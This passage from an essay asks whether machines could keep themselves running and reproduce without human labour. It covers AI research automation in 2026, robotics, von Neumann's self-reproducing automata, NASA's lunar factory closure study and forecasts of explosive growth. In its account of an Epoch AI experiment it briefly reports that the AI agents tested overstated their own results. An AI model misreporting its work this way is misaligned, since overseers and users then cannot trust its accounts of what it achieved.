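Restrepo agrees with Jones and Tonetti, who proposed the weak-link model, that growth no longer depends on people if machines can do every essential task. They differ over what to assume about the hardest tasks. Jones and Tonetti allow that some may always need people, and suggest helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, teaching a kindergarten class or rewiring a renovated building. Restrepo replies to such examples that quantity can make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if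 a system as skilled as the best in the world were always available. For physical work, he assumes that computers will control whatever equipment they need.

Restrepo's conclusion therefore cannot support the independence claim, because his first assumption already includes most of that claim. His distinction between kinds of work is more useful. Machines without people would not need kindergarten teachers or therapists, but they would need electricians. The tasks that matter for Butler's forecast are those that keep machines fuelled, repaired and replaced. Machines could take over all of these while people still did a good deal of work for one another.

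### AI research in 2026

AI research is a good place to look for the last human task, because companies are trying hard to automate it. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, worked with internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores, computing use and staff numbers. It estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval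 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

People still direct the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AI served largely as a research assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

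Staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Weak links could explain the difference. If AI made 55% of the research process 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole process would go about twice as fast. The staff may also have overestimated their gains. In a trial that METR ran in 2025 with older tools, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress, so any weak links have not stopped the work from accelerating.

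In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking that AI research could speed up substantially before full automation. Weaving sped up in this way, with weavers' output rising fiftyfold while each loom still needed a person. An AI company could likewise progress very fast and still depend on a few researchers.

Other tests in 2026 focused on the parts of research that are hardest to automate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's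 Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but had already seen the method, so their results don't show whether they would have thought of it themselves.

Epoch AI set a demanding standard by comparing the agents with a human idea that had worked well enough to publish. Most researchers with the same budget and problem would probably fall short too. The test also covered only one method, and METR's findings concern newer models that Anthropic had not released. Epoch AI's result is better evidence that agents cannot reliably replace the best human ideas than that they are worse than an average researcher.

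*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. The essay argues that agents do much better where success is easy to check, which is also where most benchmarks test them. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six leading models had attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none had met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

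These results are consistent with machines taking over the easier tasks first. Epoch AI has begun to list the tasks involved in AI research, dividing it into more than sixty and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. If it repeats the ratings every year, the lowest ones will be more informative than the average, because the average could rise from 3 to 4 while a few tasks stay at 0.

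### Physical work

Physical work matters more to the philosopher's forecast, because a machine that runs itself must be able to do manual tasks as well as think. Carmakers including BMW and Mercedes-Benz have tested humanoid robots in their factories.

Suppose such a robot packs parts and succeeds in 96 of every 100 attempts. A worker has to fix the other four, which takes as long as packing those parts by hand. Human labour per part then falls by 96%, and one worker can look after 25 robots, much as a weaver minded a row of looms. Mistakes are more likely when a job has many steps. At 96% a step, a robot would get through ten steps without a mistake about two times in three, and fifty steps about one time in eight.

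Work outside a prepared production line is even harder to automate. Jones and Tonetti cite a paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, that tasks people find hard tend to be easy to automate, and vice versa. Millions of years of evolution shaped how people walk, see and use their hands, but did not prepare them for chess or difficult mathematics. If the pattern holds, repairing machines will be among the later tasks to be automated, because it takes mechanics into cramped and unfamiliar places.

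A person can pick up a dropped part in a few seconds, but replacing a worn-out joint takes a mechanic and a spare, which a person or a machine has to make.

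## Machines that make machines

To do without people, machines would have to make spare joints as well as fit them, and also make the machines that make joints. Butler's philosopher takes up this problem in *The Machines—Continued*, the second of the three chapters on machines. Some acquaintances have told him that machines can never come alive because they have no reproductive system.

### The clover and the bee

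The philosopher grants that nobody will see two steam engines with "young ones playing about the door of the shed", but he counts any system for reproduction as a reproductive system, even one that needs outside help. His example is red clover, which cannot reproduce unless a humble bee (now usually called a bumblebee) fertilises it. In his view, people may help machines reproduce in a similar way.

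His critics also say that machines do not reproduce their own kind. A machine can make a thimble, but a thimble cannot make another thimble. The philosopher answers that a butterfly does not directly produce a butterfly either. It lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis. This comparison is weak, because the egg eventually becomes a butterfly, while the thimble produces nothing.

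Machine tools would have been a better example. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutter, and workshops in 1872 used lathes to cut screws and spindles for new lathes. One lathe cannot make all its own parts, but a set of about a dozen different machine tools can make nearly all the parts for the whole set, as long as people run the tools and assemble the parts.

The philosopher writes that a complicated machine is "a city or society" and that each part of a steam engine has "its own special breeders". He suggests that perhaps only a few classes of machine will be fertile, just as only a few ants in a nest breed while the rest gather food. Taylor and Dorin describe this as collective reproduction, in which different kinds of machine reproduce as a group, although no single machine copies itself.

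The comparison with clover answers the critics, but clover still dies out without bees. New Zealand, where Butler had farmed sheep, had no native bumblebees, so the settlers' red clover set very little seed and farmers had to keep importing more. British bumblebees released there in 1885 solved the problem.

People also did far more for the machines of 1872 than a bee does for clover. The bee carries pollen and the plant does the rest, but people drew the plans, dug the ore, ran the lathes and fitted the parts together.

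### Von Neumann's constructor

The philosopher never explains how a machine could make another as complicated as itself. There is an old argument that this is impossible. A maker seems to need a plan of the product as well as the tools to make it, so it should always be more complicated than what it makes, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), a NASA study, gives a common version of the argument, that an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars will ever make an assembly line. Living things appear to be exempt. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes from Binghamton University, describes this contrast between machines and living things as the puzzle that the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann wanted to solve.

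Von Neumann gave his answer in a lecture in September 1948, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He imagined a machine moving about among an unlimited supply of spare parts. It consists of:

- a constructor, A, which can build any machine if it has a description of that machine on a tape
- a copier, B, which duplicates any tape
- a controller, C, which makes A and B work in the right order
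- a tape that describes A, B and C

To reproduce the machine, C first switches on A, which reads the tape and builds a new A, B and C. Then C switches on B, which copies the tape. Finally, C puts the copy into the new machine and starts it. The new machine can then reproduce in the same way.

The scheme works because the tape does not have to describe itself. Suppose that A, B and C have 100 parts altogether and that the tape needs 10 symbols to describe each part. The tape is then 1,000 symbols long. If it also had to describe those symbols in the same way, it would need 10,000 more, then 100,000 to describe the 10,000, and so on for ever. B avoids this by copying the symbols one by one without interpreting them.

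The scheme also shows that a machine can build one more complicated than itself. Given a tape of 1,500 symbols that describes 150 parts, the 100-part machine will build a 150-part machine. A does not have to change, because the complexity of the product depends on the tape. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some threshold of complexity can make only simpler ones, and that machines above it can make machines as complicated as themselves or more so.

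Living cells turned out to use the same arrangement. Some enzymes copy DNA without carrying out its instructions, and other parts of the cell read it to make proteins. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote in 1944 that chromosomes contain both the plan of an organism and the means of carrying it out. The Binghamton notes quote the biologist Sydney Brenner's correction, that the code contains "only a description of the executive function, not the function itself". In a Web of Stories interview, Brenner explained the point by going through von Neumann's automata one by one.

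Copying errors would allow such machines to evolve. If B miscopies the description of A, B or C, the offspring will usually be unable to reproduce. But the tape can also describe another device, D, that does some other job. A mistake in that section gives the offspring a slightly different D, and the offspring passes the altered tape to its descendants. If the new D is better at finding parts, say, machines that have it will multiply faster. Damage to a machine's body does not pass to its offspring, because a bent arm leaves the tape unchanged.

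A device like D also makes a self-reproducing machine useful to people. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, uses the term "maker-replicator" for one that also makes other goods, and traces the idea to von Neumann's work.

According to NASA's study, von Neumann hardly touched the question of whether a line of machines would become better in practice. He described the machine among the spare parts only informally, and his rigorous proof concerned an imaginary checkerboard on which every square can be in one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. He left the proof unfinished when he died in 1957, and Arthur Burks completed and published it in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). In 1995 Umberto Pesavento demonstrated a working version on a computer, with a few extra states.

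A machine on a checkerboard does not have to mine ore. Von Neumann knew that whether a machine can reproduce itself depends on what it starts with, and that the problem becomes trivial if the machine starts with enough ready-made parts. NASA's team gave the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. This would count as reproduction even though others had done nearly all the work of building the second robot.

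### Closure

In engineering, a production system's closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and operations that it can supply. NASA's study divides closure into three kinds. A system has matter closure if it can make and assemble all its own parts, energy closure if it can power itself, and information closure if it can direct the whole process without outside help.

A system can have two of these and still be unable to make more of itself. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", robots do most of the work in the factory that makes them, but the formula for the living material in their bodies is locked in a safe. Taylor and Dorin note that when the robots rebel and surround the factory, the formula is the only thing the people have left to bargain with.

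Making all of a factory's parts in-house is hard because every machine added to make them has parts of its own. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires it to add, on average, m further kinds, which need more in turn. If m is less than 1, the total is 1,000 ÷ (1 − m), or 2,000 kinds when m is 0.5 and 10,000 when m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends. NASA's team argued that the list must be finite, because the industrial economy as a whole already makes all the machines it uses. The team wrote that the minimum size of such an economy "remains unknown".

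The team worked on the question in the summer of 1980 by designing a factory for the Moon. A "seed" of 100 tonnes, about the combined payload of four Apollo landings, would contain robots to mine and pave the surface, a chemical plant to extract useful elements from the soil, and machines to cast, cut and assemble parts. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts. Each year the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components, enough for one copy. The team had chosen the one-year copying time beforehand as a trial value. They found their estimates consistent with it, but called the figures crude and the design a proof of principle.

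If setting up took one year and the number of factories doubled every year after that, there would be 1,024 factories at the end of the eleventh year. These are working years, each of which takes two calendar years in the team's table, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar night. The study's claim that output could reach a million tonnes a year within ten years also refers to working years, and it assumes that all the factories cooperate perfectly on each new copy. If each factory built only its own copy, output after ten working years would be 51,200 tonnes.

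The closure of 90–96% sometimes attributed to the study comes from earlier research on space manufacturing plants that did not copy themselves. The team itself calculated how much lunar soil a factory would need for its raw materials. A factory restricted to 18 chemical elements would need 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery, while one that used all 84 elements found in American industry would need 2,984 kilograms. In both cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms would supply more than 90% of the material, so most of the soil is needed only for the remainder.

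The team therefore thought it might be cheaper to import 5–10% of each factory from Earth, probably the microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts", because a body needs vitamins in tiny amounts and cannot make them.

Even small imports add up when the number of factories keeps doubling. At 96% closure, each new 100-tonne factory needs 4 tonnes from outside, and growing from one factory to 1,024 means building 1,023 of them:

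| Closure | Imports per copy | Imports needed to reach 1,024 factories | Factory built per tonne imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10,230 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 4,092 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 1,023 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| 100% | none | none | no limit |

Suppose that rockets can deliver only 100 tonnes a year. At 96% closure, the factories can double every year until there are 32 of them. The next doubling would need 128 tonnes, so from then on they can add only 25 factories a year, and reaching 1,024 takes about 40 more years instead of five. Whoever controls the rockets therefore also controls how fast the factories multiply, even if the cargo is light.

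High closure is still very attractive. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes an earlier plan to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon with 100 tonnes of equipment. Equipment that could not copy itself would take 6,000 years. Equipment that copied itself once a year would grow to 4,096 sets after 12 years, and these could make the cells in another year and a half.

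A later team of NASA researchers proposed approaching full closure gradually. In *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, they calculated that landing about 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over some 20 years would be enough to do this. People on Earth would operate the equipment by remote control at first, and each generation of machines would make a larger share of the next. By the end there would be 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 humanoid robots, or far more if manufacturing went faster.

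Not all of these designs exclude people. NASA's team pointed out that a factory with people living in it can also reproduce, and that a lunar factory might be uneconomical without a few people to handle unforeseen problems. Those people would help the factory reproduce, as bees help clover in Butler's comparison.

### Printers and robots that grow

The first physical self-copying devices relied on elaborate parts. In the late 1950s the American chemist Homer Jacobson built a model railway on which a pair of cars assembled a second pair from cars on the sidings. The railway demonstrated the logic of self-copying, but Jacobson had to supply complete cars.

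The most successful attempt to make a machine from simpler materials is the RepRap, a 3D printer that builds up objects from melted plastic. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, began the project in 2005 and gave the designs away. In May 2008 a RepRap made from another RepRap's printed parts began printing a part for a third machine within minutes of being completed. The early models could make roughly half of their own parts, not counting screws and other fasteners. Their owners bought the motors, electronics and metal rods, and put the machines together by hand. By 2011 the developers estimated that people had built about 4,500 RepRaps.

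Bowyer based his plan on the partnership between flowers and insects, which Butler's philosopher had also used. Flowers give insects nectar, and the insects help the flowers reproduce. A RepRap would give people useful objects, and in return they would assemble more RepRaps.

People stopped preferring printers that could copy themselves, however. The Czech company Prusa still prints many of its printers' plastic parts on hundreds of its own machines, but cheap printers with factory-moulded parts have taken much of the market since 2022. Moulding a plastic part takes seconds, while printing one may take hours. Buyers wanted a good printer at a low price, and hardly any of them cared whether it could make another. Butler's philosopher thought that people's interest in better machines would lead them to improve the machines' reproductive system, and it did, but through specialised factories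 rather than machines that copy themselves.

Robots that build themselves from modules are newer. In July 2025 Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University described what they called "robot metabolism". Their basic unit, the Truss Link, is a motorised bar that lengthens and shortens and has magnets at its ends. The bars crawled, joined into flat shapes and folded into three-dimensional ones. One pyramid-shaped robot attached an extra bar, used it like a walking stick and moved downhill more than 66% faster.

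The robots grew by absorbing finished modules that already contained motors and batteries, and no Truss Link has made another. The experiment is closer to repair than to reproduction. That would still be useful, since a robot that can take parts from a broken one needs a mechanic less often.

### The work people still do

Robots have been building robots for more than forty years. In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc announced a plant near Mount Fuji where robots would make other industrial robots, with about 100 people supervising. By the early 2000s parts of its factories could run for up to 30 days without anybody on the floor. Fanuc still employs about ten thousand people, who design the robots, order materials, maintain the lines, and sell and service the products. Its factories also depend on suppliers of steel, bearings, magnets and chips.

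Chips are the hardest of these to replace. In a modern chip plant, automatic carriers move silicon wafers between machines, and few people need to enter the clean rooms. But the largest manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, employs more than 80,000 people, many of them engineers who adjust the processes and find out why chips fail. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Its newest type weighs about 150 tonnes. Intel's first arrived in 250 crates, and 250 engineers took six months to assemble it.

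NASA's team allowed 3 tonnes for making electronics in a 100-tonne factory. A lunar factory could manage with cruder chips than a modern data centre uses, but a factory that size could not copy today's most advanced robots. Closure by weight is misleading here, because the few grams of chips in such a robot require some of the largest factories on Earth.

Mines vary widely in how much human labour they use. In the Pilbara region of Western Australia, Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains that staff oversee from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Mechanics still have to change the tyres and repair the diggers. Some of the cobalt in the world's batteries comes from miners in the Democratic Republic of Congo who dig with hand tools.

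Supplying electricity also takes more manual work than it appears to. The large transformers that connect power stations to the grid are mostly made to order, and skilled workers still wind many of their copper coils by hand. Crews trim trees under power lines and replace poles after storms. A nuclear reactor can run for 18 months to two years between refuellings, but each refuelling usually takes hundreds of extra workers.

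The computers that run AI would probably outlast their power supply if everybody stopped work. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the job 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three needed significant work by staff. About 220 of the faults involved the chips or their memory. Even if each of those had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9% of its chips in a year at that rate, and half in seven or eight years.

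The grid fails much more easily. In August 2003, some overloaded power lines in Ohio sagged into trees while a software fault kept the alarms silent, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power that afternoon. Data centres commonly keep enough diesel for a day or two. One with its own solar panels and batteries could run much longer, until its pumps, fans or power electronics failed with nobody to replace them. AI systems operating without people in 2026 would therefore last perhaps days on the ordinary grid, and at best a few years on a specially prepared site. These are rough guesses, but in neither case could the systems make new chips.

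### Forecasts of a self-expanding economy

Some researchers expect machines to close these gaps soon after AI can do all the mental work that people do. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the funding organisation Coefficient Giving estimated how fast a fully automated economy could then grow. He used the American government's input–output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and replaced human workers with robots and computer chips. His method for finding the maximum growth rate comes from von Neumann's work on the mathematics of expanding economies.

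Binder found that such an economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, because extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them. An economy that could build its own workers could reinvest far more. Even if it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result, since they are a small part of the total.

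The tables are good evidence that existing industry, with the methods of 2017, makes enough steel, machinery and electricity to reproduce itself quickly if labour is no obstacle. Binder assumes that machines will be able to do the labour, which the tables cannot show. He acknowledges that current AI is not close to this, and that the factories needed do not yet exist.

He argues that robots are limited by their control, not their hardware. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and have performed surgery with them, so a machine with a competent operator can already do skilled physical work. The argument is strong for tasks that people have done by remote control, but weaker for winding a transformer or aligning a lithography machine, where workers rely on touch and on knowledge that nobody has written down.

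Binder also considers what would happen if some tasks still needed people. Under the weak-link rule, if people still had to do one task in 20 and everybody worked on it, output could grow up to 20-fold. At one doubling a year, the economy would reach that limit in a little over four years. He expects somebody to have automated the last tasks by then, but gives no evidence. He also treats workers as interchangeable, although a lorry driver could not maintain a lithography machine after a short course.

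Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought reached a similar figure in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect three stages. AI would first direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace those workers, and the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do. The forecast for this last stage is by far the least certain, because it rests mostly on comparisons with biology and on experience curves extended far beyond the data.

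Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later helped found Mechanize, wrote a more cautious review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They judged that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was unwarranted. The questions they left open included physical bottlenecks in production, regulation and the speed of automation.

In Binder's account, people play a large part at the start of the transition. The first robot factories would compete for scarce machine tools and construction workers, and doubling the electricity supply would take about four years. During the boom, he writes, factories might well employ more people than before.
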